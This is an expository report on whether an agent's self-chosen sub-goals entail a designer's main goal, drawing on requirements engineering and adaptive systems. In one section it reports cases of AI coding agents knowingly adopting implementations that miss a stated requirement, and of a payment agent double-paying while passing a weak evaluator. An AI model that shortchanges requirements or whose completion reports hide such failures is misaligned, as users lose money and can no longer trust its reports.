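# Whether satisfying an AI agent's chosen sub-goals guarantees the designer's main goals

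## Goals, sub-goals and the argument for a guarantee

The designer of a software agent usually gives it one main goal and lets it work out the steps. The agent chooses sub-goals, pursues them and reports each one as it finishes. The designer then wants to infer from these reports that the main goal has been met. That inference is valid if five premises all hold. Any one of them can fail while the other four hold, and the agent can then report every sub-goal as finished even though the main goal has not been met.

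Several fields came to this problem in different ways. In requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that studies what a system is for, Pamela Zave recalls that she and Michael Jackson started out on formal methods but felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basics such as what it means to refine a requirement. Agent programmers, who write software with explicit goals and plans, met the problem when they had to decide when a program may drop a goal as finished. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, met it in learning systems that scored well on their objective but still did the wrong thing. The fields were not entirely separate, since the diagrams that requirements engineers use to break down goals trace back to earlier work in artificial intelligence, according to van Lamsweerde's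 *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001).

### Goals and how they break down

Van Lamsweerde defines a goal as an objective that the system under consideration should achieve. A goal expresses a wish about the world rather than a description of it. "Train doors shall be closed while the train is moving" is a goal, whereas "A train is moving if and only if its speed is non-zero" is a fact that engineers cannot change. In the same literature, an agent is any active component with a choice of behaviour, so drivers and passengers count as well as programs. In this report, the agent is a piece of software, and the designer is the person or organisation that gives it its main goal.

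A sub-goal is a goal that an agent pursues because achieving it should help achieve a higher goal, called its parent goal. A parent goal can be broken down in two ways. In an AND-refinement, the agent has to satisfy every sub-goal. In an OR-refinement, it has alternatives, any one of which should be enough. Baresi and Pasquale, in *Adaptation Goals for Adaptive Service-oriented Architectures*, illustrate both with an invented news provider. Its main goal, providing news, has an AND-refinement into four sub-goals: find the news, show it to whoever requested it, keep the quality of service high and keep costs low. Finding news has an OR-refinement into text and graphics. Customers prefer graphics, but the provider switches to text when the servers can't keep up with requests, so it chooses between the alternatives while the system is running.

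Some of the provider's goals are soft goals, qualities that a system satisfies to a degree and that designers use to rank alternatives. Baresi and Pasquale score response time as 1 below three seconds, 0 above seven, and somewhere in between otherwise. For such goals, van Lamsweerde uses the term "satisficing", which means reaching the parent goal within acceptable limits. A designer can guarantee a soft goal only after setting a threshold that a response either meets or misses, such as an answer within seven seconds.

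The word "refinement" can mislead because some definitions already include the guarantee. Under van Lamsweerde's 2001 definition, satisfying all the sub-goals of an AND-refinement is sufficient for satisfying the parent goal, so a set that leaves out something needed is not a refinement. Respect-IT's *Tutorial* (2007) on KAOS, a method for modelling goals, likewise requires the sub-goals together to entail the parent. A list of sub-goals that an agent has just made up can't be assumed to meet these definitions. It is safer to use "AND-refinement" for any set of sub-goals that the agent treats as jointly sufficient, and "complete refinement" only for a set that, together with the domain assumptions, logically entails the parent.

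A domain assumption is a statement about the environment that the agent does not enforce, but that we rely on to infer that satisfying the sub-goals satisfies the parent goal. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo glossary based on Zave and Jackson's work, puts such statements in the indicative mood, meaning that they describe the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it.

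### Agents that choose while they run

The news provider is a self-adaptive system, which is software that monitors itself and its environment and changes its own behaviour at run time to keep meeting its goals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, divide such a system into a managed system, which does the work that users care about, and a managing system, which runs a feedback loop over it. The loop monitors the surroundings and the system's own state, analyses whether the goals hold and what the options are if they do not, plans a change, and executes the plan.

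*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) illustrates the loop with a drone. One component observes the drone and its environment, and another decides whether the drone should change what it is doing. A planning component may then plan how to abandon the mission and land safely, and the last component carries out the plan. Landing safely is a new sub-goal that the drone adopts during the flight.

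*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed this division of labour, with administrators supplying high-level objectives and systems working out the details as they run. A requirements engineer can check a refinement of goals into sub-goals on paper before anyone builds the system. But when an adaptive system or a language-model agent (an AI system that writes a plan and carries it out with software tools) picks its own sub-goals, the refinement is produced only during the run, and often the same software then decides whether the sub-goals hold.

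### From the intended goal to the report

Suppose a woman wants her father to see a specialist at 9:40 on Thursday and to bring his scans. She tells an AI assistant, "Get Dad to the clinic by 9:40." The assistant chooses two sub-goals, a taxi at the door and her father ready at the door, both by nine o'clock. At nine it sends her two messages saying that both are done.

The intended goal is what the woman wants to happen, whether or not she has written it down. Here, it is a consultation with the scans. The stated goal is the sentence she typed, which leaves out the scans. The sub-goals are getting the taxi and having the father ready, which the program chose and she may never have seen. The reports are the two messages. People easily mistake one of these for the next, and recent work on AI agents shows gaps between each one and the next.

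Designers' stated goals often leave out part of what they intend. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classes a requirement as explicit if the auditor can quote a clause of the prompt that states it, and as implicit otherwise. When an agent fails to meet an implicit requirement, it is hard to tell why from the results alone. The agent may have had no way to know about the requirement, or it may have recognised it and skipped it, since rewards based on tests give no credit for behaviour that no test covers.

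What an agent sets out to do can also differ from the stated goal. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider an implementation that meets a requirement but later commit to one that does not, for a reason they find acceptable. In one example, an agent running a DeepSeek model first considered applying new data only to the fields that had failed, which would have met the requirement. It then followed a preference for a different design and wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The agent's preference and its reasons for accepting the design did not come from the task description.

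Reports and checks can also fail to match the facts. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers and then email them. The experimenters made the first payment, to Alex, return an error even though the money had gone through. In one run the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 and paid the other seven. In a second run it started again from Alex without looking, so Alex received $400, the balance ran out and the last payment came from the user's card. Both runs passed all eleven requirements of the task's evaluator, which checked the recipients and the size of each payment but didn't check for duplicates. If "send $200 to each" means once, the evaluator tested for less than the stated goal; on a looser reading, the stated goal itself fell short of what the user intended.

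### The five premises

In this section, I stands for the intended goal, S for the stated goal, G₁ to Gₙ for the sub-goals the agent chose, and A for the domain assumptions.

1. Adequacy: if S holds, I holds.
2. Sufficiency: G₁ to Gₙ, holding together as required, entail S when A is true.
3. True assumptions: A is true during the run.
4. Joint satisfaction: if the agent achieves each of G₁ to Gₙ, they also hold together when the entailment needs them to.
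5. Correct detection: if the agent reports a sub-goal as achieved, it has achieved that sub-goal.

Suppose the agent has reported every sub-goal. Correct detection implies that it has achieved each of them at some time, and joint satisfaction implies that they hold in the combination that the entailment needs. A is true by the premise of true assumptions. Sufficiency then yields S, and adequacy yields I. Without the "if" in joint satisfaction, the premise would simply assert that the sub-goals hold, and the argument would not need the agent's reports.

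The middle of this argument is well established in requirements engineering. Van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, calls it a satisfaction argument and writes it R, E, D ⊢ G. The requirements R are goals that the software alone is responsible for, the expectations E are goals that people or devices outside it are responsible for, and D is the properties of the domain. Together they prove the goal G. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, adds two questions that developers cannot settle by proof. The first is whether they found all the relevant requirements, which bears on adequacy. The second is whether they understood the relevant properties of the domain, which bears on the truth of the assumptions.

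In the clinic example, the program relies on the assumptions that a ready passenger gets into a waiting taxi and that the drive takes at most forty minutes. Under these assumptions, if the taxi is at the door at the same moment as the father, he is ready to leave, and it is no later than nine, then he must arrive by 9:40.

Without adequacy, the father arrives on time but without his scans, even though everything the woman typed has come true. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce human error, but also to magnify the consequences of any error people make in specifying goals.

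Without sufficiency, the program might choose the taxi as its only sub-goal. The taxi could then come, and the report could be accurate, while the father is still in the shower. If the assumptions are false, both sub-goals can hold and a burst water main can still make the drive take an hour. In Easterbrook's example, a door opens to anyone with a valid password. The software meets its specification, but the building is insecure because staff share their passwords.

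Joint satisfaction fails if the taxi arrives at 8:45, waits five minutes and leaves, and the father comes down at 8:55. The program achieves both sub-goals and reports both correctly, but the two are never true at the same time. Respect-IT counts goals as conflicting when the system can reach a state in which it cannot satisfy both at once. This failure does not require such a conflict, because the taxi and the father could have been at the door together.

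Correct detection fails if the program reports the taxi as present because the taxi company confirmed a booking. Software is always exposed to this error because it works from signals. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of an automatic handbrake in *From Worlds to Machines*. The requirement concerns a physical brake and engine, but the software can only set one variable when another has a certain value. His 2001 survey calls goals that require such variables to match the physical state "accuracy goals" and adds that engineers often overlook them. The premise requires only that any sub-goal the agent reports as achieved has been achieved. If the agent achieves a sub-goal and fails to notice, the argument still holds, though the agent may waste effort or, like the agent that paid Alex twice, do damage by trying again.

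The outcome can still happen when a premise is false. For example, a neighbour may drive the father to the clinic after the taxi has gone. But the woman no longer has a reason to infer, from the two messages alone, that he got there.

### Guarantee, probability and correlation

A guarantee here means that there is no possible situation in which all five premises are true and every report is present, but the intended goal is false. It is conditional, and anyone can create one by adding assumptions. If 98 per cent of drives to the clinic take under forty minutes, the sub-goals make a timely arrival likely. If we also assume that today's drive is one of those, the sub-goals and this assumption together entail a timely arrival. There is still a 2 per cent risk that the assumption is false, so the father's chance of arriving on time does not change.

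A designer who is unsure of the premises can still estimate an upper limit on the risk of failure. Once all the reports have arrived, the chance that the intended goal fails is at most the sum of the chances that each premise fails, so five premises with a 5 per cent risk each leave a risk of up to 25 per cent. Correct detection is especially hard to maintain over long plans. If a plan has twenty sub-goals, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false report, the chance of at least one false report is about 18 per cent. Such risks may be tolerable for a news site but not for a train's doors, and high confidence in each premise separately is a poor substitute for checking the whole.

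A correlation between the sub-goal and the main goal is a weaker link still. Perhaps, over the past year, the father reached the clinic on nearly every morning when a taxi stood at his door. If a neighbour ordered those taxis, got him dressed and rode along, that record is little evidence of what would happen on a morning when a program orders the taxi and the neighbour stays at home. A sub-goal can track the main goal closely as long as something else produces both. The correlation can break down once an agent pursues the sub-goal directly, especially when it optimises the sub-goal as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

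## When sub-goals entail the main goal

The sufficiency premise is strongest when the sub-goals and domain assumptions logically entail the main goal. KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), the goal-modelling method that van Lamsweerde and his colleagues developed, requires this entailment for a refinement to be correct.

### What a correct refinement needs

An engineer using KAOS finds sub-goals by asking how the system could achieve a goal, and parent goals by asking why anyone wants it. She keeps breaking goals down until a single agent (a program, device or person) can take responsibility for each lowest-level goal. *Software Requirements Engineering* (Cailliau, 2018), a thesis that van Lamsweerde supervised, gives three conditions for refining a parent goal G into sub-goals SG₁ to SGₙ. In these conditions, Dom stands for the known properties of the domain.

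- Complete: SG₁, ..., SGₙ, Dom ⊨ G. The sub-goals and the domain properties together entail the parent.
- Consistent: SG₁, ..., SGₙ, Dom ⊭ false. The sub-goals contradict neither each other nor the domain.
- Minimal: without any one of the sub-goals, the others and Dom no longer entail G.

Goals in KAOS are statements about histories, the sequences of states that the software and its surroundings pass through. Completeness therefore means that G holds in every history where the sub-goals and the domain properties hold.

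Completeness provides the guarantee, but the guarantee is useless unless the sub-goals are also consistent. If no history satisfies all the sub-goals, they entail every statement, including the main goal. A program that planned both to order a taxi and not to order one could then "prove" that the father reaches the clinic. Minimality matters less, because a redundant sub-goal wastes effort but cannot break an entailment. Cailliau asks only that refinements be "ideally" minimal.

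A refinement can meet all three conditions and still be useless. Every goal entails itself, so an agent could "refine" its main goal into one sub-goal with the same wording. A refinement is useful when its sub-goals are easier to achieve than the parent. Van Lamsweerde requires that an agent be able to realise any goal it is responsible for, given what it can observe and control. An agent can't realise a goal that depends on a variable it can't control or requires it to know the future. He also counts a goal as unrealisable if its target has no deadline, since no finite record could show that an agent had failed to do something "eventually".

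Complete refinements can be chained. If the sub-goals entail the main goal, and each sub-goal has its own complete refinement, then the lowest-level goals entail the main goal, given all the domain assumptions used along the way. But refinements that are each consistent can conflict when combined. Suppose the clinic program refines "father ready by nine" into a plan that includes phoning him at 8:50, and refines "taxi at the door by nine" into a plan that includes keeping his line free at 8:50 for the driver. Each plan is consistent on its own, and the two sub-goals are consistent with each other, but no history contains both plans, and an engineer who checks each refinement separately will miss the conflict.

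### From the program to the world

Zave and Jackson apply the same test at the boundary between software and its surroundings. The software's specification, together with knowledge of the domain, must entail the requirement. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach this rule to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. According to Zave, the framework she and Jackson published in 1997 makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully.

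The rule depends on distinguishing requirements, specifications and the environment. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, and a specification as containing enough for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything more about that environment. *Supporting the Systematic Goal Refinement in KAOS using the Six-Variable Model* (Ulfat-Bunyadi, Mohammadi and Heisel, 2018) describes the environment as a part of the real world whose current behaviour is unsatisfactory and which the machine is meant to improve.

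Van Lamsweerde's lecture slides of 2003 apply the rule to train doors:

- Requirement: whenever the train is moving, the doors are closed.
- Specification: whenever the measured speed is not zero, the variable doorsState has the value "closed".
- Domain property: the train is moving if and only if the measured speed is not zero.

If the train is moving, the domain property implies that its measured speed is not zero, and the specification then implies that doorsState is "closed". But the requirement is about the physical doors, and none of the three lines connects them to the variable. The proof needs another domain property, that the doors are closed whenever doorsState is "closed", which is false if a bag is stuck in the door. The slides give the speed property as an illustration and don't set out the whole proof, but writing it out line by line would reveal the missing property.

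KAOS applies this test at every level of the goal graph, while Zave and Jackson apply it at the interface between the program and the world. An agent that works through software tools needs the test in both places, because a confirmed booking doesn't guarantee that a car will arrive.

### The ambulance goal

A larger example comes from van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, who modelled ambulance dispatching in London, a service whose failures others had already documented. In plain words, one goal of the dispatching system is that for every answered call about an incident, an ambulance that could reach the scene within 11 minutes should be mobilised, and that mobilising it should take less than 3 minutes. The formal version is:

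Responded(cl) ∧ About(cl, inc) ⇒ ◊≤3m ∃a [Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ ●(Available(a) ∧ TimeDist(a.Loc, inc.Loc) ≤ 11)]

The arrow ⇒ means that, at every point in the history, if the left side is true, so is the right. The sign ◊≤3m means "at some point within three minutes", ∃a means "there is an ambulance a", and ● means "in the state just before". So whenever someone has answered a call about an incident, an ambulance must be mobilised for it within three minutes, and just before it was mobilised, that ambulance must have been available and no more than 11 minutes away.

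This formula can hold even if a call goes unanswered or no ambulance arrives. Van Lamsweerde and Letier define "mobilised" as having a crew assigned and the incident's location as the destination. The 11 minutes limit how far away the ambulance may be when the dispatcher picks it, not how long it takes to get there. Arrival is part of a higher-level goal, which follows from this one only with further assumptions about traffic and crews.

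The goal has three sub-goals: the dispatcher files the incident, an ambulance is allocated to it, and the allocated ambulance is mobilised. This refinement creates a proof obligation to show that the formal statements of the sub-goals together entail that of the parent goal.

To see what the proof would need, suppose each sub-goal has a one-minute deadline. The dispatcher files the incident within a minute of answering the call. Within a minute of that, the system allocates an available ambulance at most 11 minutes away, and within another minute that ambulance is mobilised. These deadlines add up to three minutes, which is the parent goal's deadline. If the last step had two minutes, every sub-goal could hold while the parent missed its deadline.

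But the proof still fails, because the parent goal requires the ambulance to be available and close just before mobilisation, and the sub-goals ensure this only at allocation, which may be up to a minute earlier. In that minute the ambulance could drive out of range or become unavailable because its crew has stopped to help someone else, so the sub-goals can all hold when the parent goal doesn't. This gap is easy to miss when the sub-goals are written in ordinary English as "file, allocate, mobilise". To close it, the engineer can add a sub-goal or a domain assumption that the ambulance stays available and within 11 minutes until it is mobilised. A strict proof also has to rule out mobilisation at the very instant of allocation, when there is no state in between.

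### A missing sub-goal, worked in full

The same kind of gap appears in a much smaller model. Let the parent goal be "whenever P, eventually Q", written P ⇒ ◊Q, and let an agent choose two sub-goals:

- Response: whenever P and R, eventually Q (P ∧ R ⇒ ◊Q).
- Arrival: whenever P, eventually R (P ⇒ ◊R).

In van Lamsweerde's train system, P means that a train is on a certain block of track, R that the signal is at "go", and Q that the train is on the next block. Response is then the goal that a train moves on when it has a go signal, and arrival is the goal that a waiting train will get one. Together they seem to ensure that every train moves on. Here is a history in which they don't:

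| State | P: train on its block | R: signal at go | Q: train on next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 and all later states | false | false | false |

Arrival holds because P is true only in state 0 and R follows in state 1. Response holds trivially because the train rolls back off its block before the signal changes, so P and R are never true in the same state and Response is never triggered. The parent goal fails because P is true in state 0 and Q never becomes true.

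The repair is a further sub-goal:

- Persistence: whenever P, P stays true until Q (P ⇒ P W Q).

The W is the "weak until" of temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with statements about time. P W Q means that P remains true until Q becomes true, or forever if Q never does.

The proof starts from any state in which P is true. By persistence, either Q becomes true at some point, so the parent goal holds for that state, or P stays true forever. In the second case, arrival ensures that R is true at some later moment, when P is also true. Response then ensures that Q follows, so the parent goal holds in both cases. Van Lamsweerde's printed proof uses the same reasoning and takes eleven lines of temporal logic.

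The repaired set also meets the other two conditions. It is consistent because all the sub-goals hold in a history where P, R and Q are true in every state. It is minimal because removing any one sub-goal allows a history in which the others hold and the parent fails. The table above covers the removal of persistence. Without response, P and R could be true forever while Q is never true. Without arrival, P could be true forever while R and Q are never true.

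A slightly different repair, P W R, doesn't work because it only requires P to stay true until R, the event the train is waiting for. P can then become false at the moment R becomes true, as happens in state 1 of the table. P has to be true together with R, and few people would notice the difference if the sub-goal were worded as "the train waits for the signal".

The same argument works with deadlines. If R occurs within *b* minutes of P, and Q follows within *a* minutes of P and R both being true, then persistence guarantees Q within *a* + *b* minutes of P.

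For an agent that reports its sub-goals one by one, persistence also affects when it can report them. The agent can report arrival as soon as the signal turns to go. But it can't truthfully report that the train stayed on its block until the train moves on, because it could still roll back before then. Similarly, if the clinic program adopts the sub-goal "taxi at the door by nine, and it waits until he gets in", the sub-goal covers the waiting, but the program can no longer mark it complete when the taxi arrives.

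### Patterns that engineers prove once

In *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996) proposed a way to avoid writing an eleven-line proof for every branch of a goal graph. Experts build a catalogue of common refinements written with placeholder letters and prove each one correct once, for instance with a theorem prover. Engineers then substitute their own conditions for the letters, and the proof still holds. Van Lamsweerde's later account of the method includes the repaired refinement above as the "case-driven" pattern.

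Another common pattern is the milestone. Cailliau applies it to a pool that stores spent nuclear fuel, where fresh water must arrive within 55 hours of a loss of cooling and the milestone is a request for water. The sub-goals are that the request is made within 5 hours of the loss of cooling and that water arrives within 50 hours of the request. This refinement needs no persistence sub-goal, because the request triggers the delivery whether or not the cooling is still off by then. The train example does need one, because the signal moves the train on only if the train is still there. An engineer therefore has to know which pattern she is using to tell which sub-goals are missing.

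The case-driven pattern also seems to underlie a goal in van Lamsweerde and Letier's library system, that the library eventually satisfies every request for a book. Its sub-goals are named SatisfiedWhenAvailable, CopyEventuallyAvailable and RequestPending, which look like response, arrival and persistence. The library's software can influence the first two. It has the least power over persistence, which is also the sub-goal an engineer is most likely to forget, because a request stays pending only if the borrower still wants the book. Van Lamsweerde and Letier note that people who ask for a resource may change their minds.

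An engineer who has only part of a refinement can search the catalogue for patterns that match that part and see how each would complete the refinement. Van Lamsweerde shows a search that returns three alternatives, which the engineer compares on soft goals such as cost. Other patterns replace a condition that an agent can't observe with one it can, such as "the train is moving" with "the measured speed is not zero", and add an accuracy goal to link the two.

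Software can also search for counterexamples directly. To check a refinement, a program looks for a history that satisfies this formula:

SG₁ ∧ ... ∧ SGₙ ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

In any such history, every sub-goal is true and the parent goal is false, so the refinement is incomplete. Van Lamsweerde describes a tool called FAUST that uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to search for these histories. The engineer chooses which trains and blocks to include and how long the history may be. When FAUST checked the train refinement without persistence, it found a history in which the train goes back to the previous block. A theorem prover would help the engineer less. According to van Lamsweerde, it needs an expert user and offers no real clue when a proof fails.

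### Goals as contracts

The proofs so far put everything the agent doesn't control into one shared stock of domain properties. Contract-based goal models attach assumptions to each goal instead. Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues (2023), in *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts*, define a contract as a set of variables together with assumptions A, which describe what the environment should do, and guarantees G, which describe what the system promises to do if the assumptions hold. A and G are sets of behaviours, or equivalently the logical formulas that pick those behaviours out. (G here is a set of guarantees and no longer the parent goal.)

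A contract (A, G) refines a contract (A′, G′) when A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′. The refining contract must work in every environment the parent contract allows for, and it must guarantee at least as much. Suppose the woman's goal for her father assumes that the roads are open and guarantees that he arrives by 9:40. The program's plan guarantees the same arrival, but it also assumes that the driver knows the code for the courtyard gate. The plan doesn't refine the goal, because when the roads are open and the driver doesn't know the code, the goal still guarantees an arrival and the plan guarantees nothing. Since A and G can be written as formulas, software can check for refinement, and it would flag the gate code before anyone ordered the taxi.

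Sub-goals also have to be combined before they can be compared with a parent. Mallozzi and colleagues compute the composition of two contracts as follows, where the bar means "everything outside this set":

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ‾(G₁ ∩ G₂)‾

The combined system must keep both guarantees, but it may not need all of A₁ and A₂, because one contract may guarantee what the other assumes. Suppose the taxi's contract assumes that a passenger comes out within five minutes of the car's arrival. The father's contract assumes that his phone is on and guarantees that he is at the door by nine and stays there. If the taxi is due at nine, the father's guarantee covers the taxi's assumption, so the combined contract assumes only that his phone is on. The extra term in the formula for A removes assumptions covered in this way.

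When writing a contract, the engineer must decide whether "P stays true until Q" is a guarantee or an assumption. It is part of a guarantee if the agent can keep P true. If P depends on a borrower being willing to wait, it is an assumption, and the parent goal must also allow for it, or the comparison between the sub-goals and the parent goal fails.

Mallozzi and colleagues use contracts to build robot controllers. Their example robot moves between five regions. By day it visits regions 1 and 2 in order, and by night regions 3 and 4, and it has to cross region 5 to get from one pair to the other. It immediately greets anyone it detects, and by day it also registers them at the next step. Each goal consists of a contract and the context in which that contract is active, such as day or night. Their software uses the contracts' formulas to generate a separate controller for each context. Each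 controller is a finite-state machine that satisfies its contract for every input the contract's assumptions allow. Another part of the system switches controllers when the context changes.

Combining two correct controllers does not guarantee a correct mission. The robot must resume where it left off, so if night falls while it is in region 1, it should go to region 2 when day returns. A day controller that started again from region 1 every morning might never reach region 2 if the days were short enough. If day and night alternated at every step, the robot would have to keep crossing region 5 and could never finish its visits. Mallozzi and colleagues therefore assume that only one context is active at a time, that every context keeps coming back, and that each one lasts for at least a minimum number of steps. Stating these assumptions makes the claim that the controllers together achieve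 the mission something to prove, and lets anyone who deploys the robot see what the claim depends on.

*Incremental Refinement of Goal Models with Contracts*, an earlier paper by Mallozzi, Nuzzo and Pelliccione, applies the idea to goal models in general. It includes algorithms that check whether goals are consistent and complete, and a tool that refines them step by step from a library. Its example is a platoon of vehicles.

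### When sufficiency is only stipulated

In most goal models, nobody has proved that the sub-goals entail the parent goal, so critics can fairly object that the guarantee is an illusion. An engineer draws lines from the parent to its sub-goals and labels the lines "AND", and the model then counts the parent as satisfied whenever the sub-goals are. Even in KAOS, a goal's formal specification is optional, as Cailliau notes.

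Some formal models have the same weakness. *Multi-Object Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models* (2016) translates goal diagrams into logical formulas. A refinement is true exactly when all its sub-goals are true, and if the refinement is true, so is its parent goal. A computer can then work out which sub-goals would satisfy the main goal, but only on the assumption that each refinement is sufficient. Lecture slides by Mylopoulos (2019) contain a similar step. The requirement is that every meeting is scheduled. The specification is that for every meeting there is a time slot that suits the participants and a free room, and that the room is booked. The domain assumption is that a meeting is scheduled if it meets these conditions. The requirement follows only because the domain assumption states what needed to be proved. That assumption is false if, for example, the room is booked but the participants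 don't come because nobody sent the invitations.

Stipulating that "if the taxi and the father are both ready, he will arrive by 9:40" makes the argument valid without lowering the risk of failure. The same is true of assuming that today's drive to the clinic will be quick. But we can time the drive on other mornings, with other passengers, whereas the only way to test the stipulation is to carry out the whole plan. A domain assumption is more useful when someone can check it without running the plan.

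The objection is right about models whose goals have no precise meaning, and it may be decisive for soft goals. But for goals that a history either meets or violates, engineers can benefit from a proof without formalising everything. Van Lamsweerde calls KAOS a "two-button" method. By default, engineers work with diagrams and plain-language definitions, and they formalise only when and where they need to. The train check needs only one refinement with three short formulas, and both the case-driven pattern and FAUST pointed to the missing sub-goal, which isn't apparent from the names of the original two, ProgressWhenGo and SignalSetToGo.

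The evidence for this reply is modest. The train refinement is a teaching example by the method's developers, and it doesn't show how often engineers overlook a sub-goal in practice or how many of those a quick check would catch. FAUST also checks only histories up to a chosen length, with a chosen set of trains and blocks, so, in van Lamsweerde's words, it can show "the presence of bugs in a goal model, not their absence". If a search finds no counterexample, there may still be one that needs a longer history or a third train. A match with a proved pattern has no such limit, as long as the conditions that replace the letters mean what the engineer thinks they mean.

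Agents that choose sub-goals at run time could in principle take them from a catalogue of proved patterns, so each choice would come with a proof. When an agent writes its sub-goals in ordinary prose, a person or program must translate them into formulas before any of these checks can start. If the translation renders "wait for the signal" as "stay on the block until the train moves on", the check will pass, even though the agent may be planning to stay only until the signal changes.

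## How an agent chooses among alternative sub-goals at run time

An agent often has to choose among several sets of sub-goals while it runs. A proof that one set entails the main goal covers only that set, so whether the guarantee still holds depends on whether anyone has checked the other sets and on what the agent assumes when it chooses.

### Filtering and ranking in goal models

In a goal model, the alternatives are the branches of the OR-refinements. *Towards Requirements-Driven Autonomic Systems Design*, by Lapouchnian, Liaskos and colleagues, gives the example of scheduling a meeting, which means collecting timetables and then choosing a schedule. A person can collect the timetables, or the system can request them from the participants or from someone such as a secretary. Either a person or the system can then choose the schedule. This gives six alternatives, and the number grows exponentially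 with the number of OR-refinements.

The agent first removes the alternatives that it can't carry out or that current conditions rule out, then ranks the rest by what they contribute to soft goals. Lapouchnian and colleagues mark contributions as "help" or "hurt" without numbers, so the scores below are only illustrative. Each total is a weighted sum of the two scores, with the weight for low effort given first.

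| Alternative | Low effort | Good schedule | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person collects and chooses | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| System collects, person chooses | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| System collects and chooses | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The agent leaves everything to the system when effort matters more than the quality of the schedule, and has a person choose the schedule when quality matters more. These two alternatives tie at equal weights. The agent chooses the third, fully manual alternative only when the weight on effort drops below 0.2. If all three alternatives do schedule the meeting, the weights affect how much work people do and how well the time suits them, but not whether the main goal is met.

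A fourth option is to book the first available room without asking anyone when they are free. This takes no effort, so it scores 1.0 on effort. If the agent guesses 0.5 for the schedule, the option's total with the effort-heavy weights is 0.85, the highest of all, even though it might turn out that nobody can attend. The weighted sum has no term for sufficiency, so the agent has to filter out insufficient options before it ranks the others.

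Filters can also let through options that don't achieve the main goal. *Taming Uncertainty in the Assurance Process of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Solano, Caldas and colleagues, 2019) models a network of sensors on a patient's body that should detect emergencies. The system can monitor vital signs by measuring blood oxygen, heart rate, temperature or blood pressure, or through a placeholder for a source still unknown at design time. Any combination counts as success, which gives up to 2⁵ ways. If only the oxygen and heart sensors are working, three ways remain: either sensor alone, or both. Software derives formulas for reliability and cost from the goal model in advance, and the running system fills in measured values to guide its choice. But the model treats any one sensor as enough by stipulation, and a thermometer that works perfectly can still miss a dangerous heart rate.

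### When the same task is enough for one patient and not for another

Guimarães, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Pragmatic Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, argue that context can also change what counts as achieving a goal. An ambulance that takes 15 minutes has arrived in time for a patient who feels dizzy, but not for one with a heart condition. They call such goals pragmatic. A pragmatic goal is still either achieved or not, unlike a soft goal, but it comes with mandatory limits that depend on the context. These are the limits for locating a patient:

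| Context | Error below | Time below |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 500 m | 120 s |
| Mobile data available | 20 m | 120 s |
| Minor discomfort | 500 m | 240 s |
| Cardiac arrhythmia | 200 m | 20 s |

If several contexts tighten the limits at once, the strictest values apply. To find a plan, the algorithm starts at the main goal and works down:

1. If the goal or task doesn't apply in the current context, return nothing.
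2. If it is a task, compare the quality that experts expect of it in this context with the limits. Return the task as a plan if it meets them, and nothing if it doesn't.
3. If it is a goal, take the stricter of its own limits and those of the goal above it.
4. Repeat the procedure for each applicable sub-goal or task below it, using those limits.
5. In an OR-refinement, return the first plan found. In an AND-refinement, combine the plans for all the branches, or return nothing if any branch has none.

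The model has four tasks for locating a patient. Suppose the last known location is available at once but off by 2,000 m, triangulating the phone's signal takes 15 seconds and is accurate to 150 m, a voice call takes 60 seconds and is accurate to 100 m, and GPS takes 90 seconds and is accurate to 10 m but needs mobile data, which the patient doesn't have. For minor discomfort, the algorithm rejects the last known location and accepts the voice call. For an arrhythmia, it rejects the voice call because 60 seconds is too long, and accepts triangulation. If the last known location is the only option left for the arrhythmia, the algorithm returns nothing and can try another branch under a higher-level goal.

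The algorithm takes the first adequate option rather than the best. For the patient with minor discomfort, it never reaches triangulation, which would have been faster, so the order in which the designer lists the tasks acts as a ranking. That does not affect the guarantee. A more serious problem is that each branch of an AND-refinement gets the whole time limit. Two tasks that take 15 seconds each would both pass a 20-second limit, but doing one after the other takes 30. Combined limits can also rule out every task. If the patient with the arrhythmia does have mobile data, the location must be accurate to 20 m within 20 seconds. None of the four tasks meets both limits, so the algorithm returns nothing, although it could have located the same patient without mobile data.

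Designers would struggle to find such cases by hand. Guimarães and colleagues gave 55 volunteers from engineering and computing a ten-minute introduction, then asked them to find workable sets of tasks for four combinations of contexts. Only 26 of their 97 answers were fully correct, and some took up to 17 minutes, while the program took less than a millisecond. The experiment tested how well people can apply the model, but it didn't test whether the model is right about patients. If triangulation actually takes 30 seconds, contrary to the model, the program will still choose it.

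### What design-time goal models leave out

Engineers originally drew goal models to compare designs. In *Runtime Goal Models*, Dalpiaz, Borgida and colleagues argue that systems which use these models to monitor and adapt themselves are using them for something they weren't made to do. A design-time model describes kinds of goals, whereas a running system produces events about particular cases, such as an e-mail to Bob about Friday's board meeting. In their meeting scheduler, the goal of e-mailing participants is AND-refined into sending mail and processing replies. The diagram doesn't require the system to send the mail before it processes a reply. It also doesn't show how many e-mails to send, or that one is waiting while another is going out.

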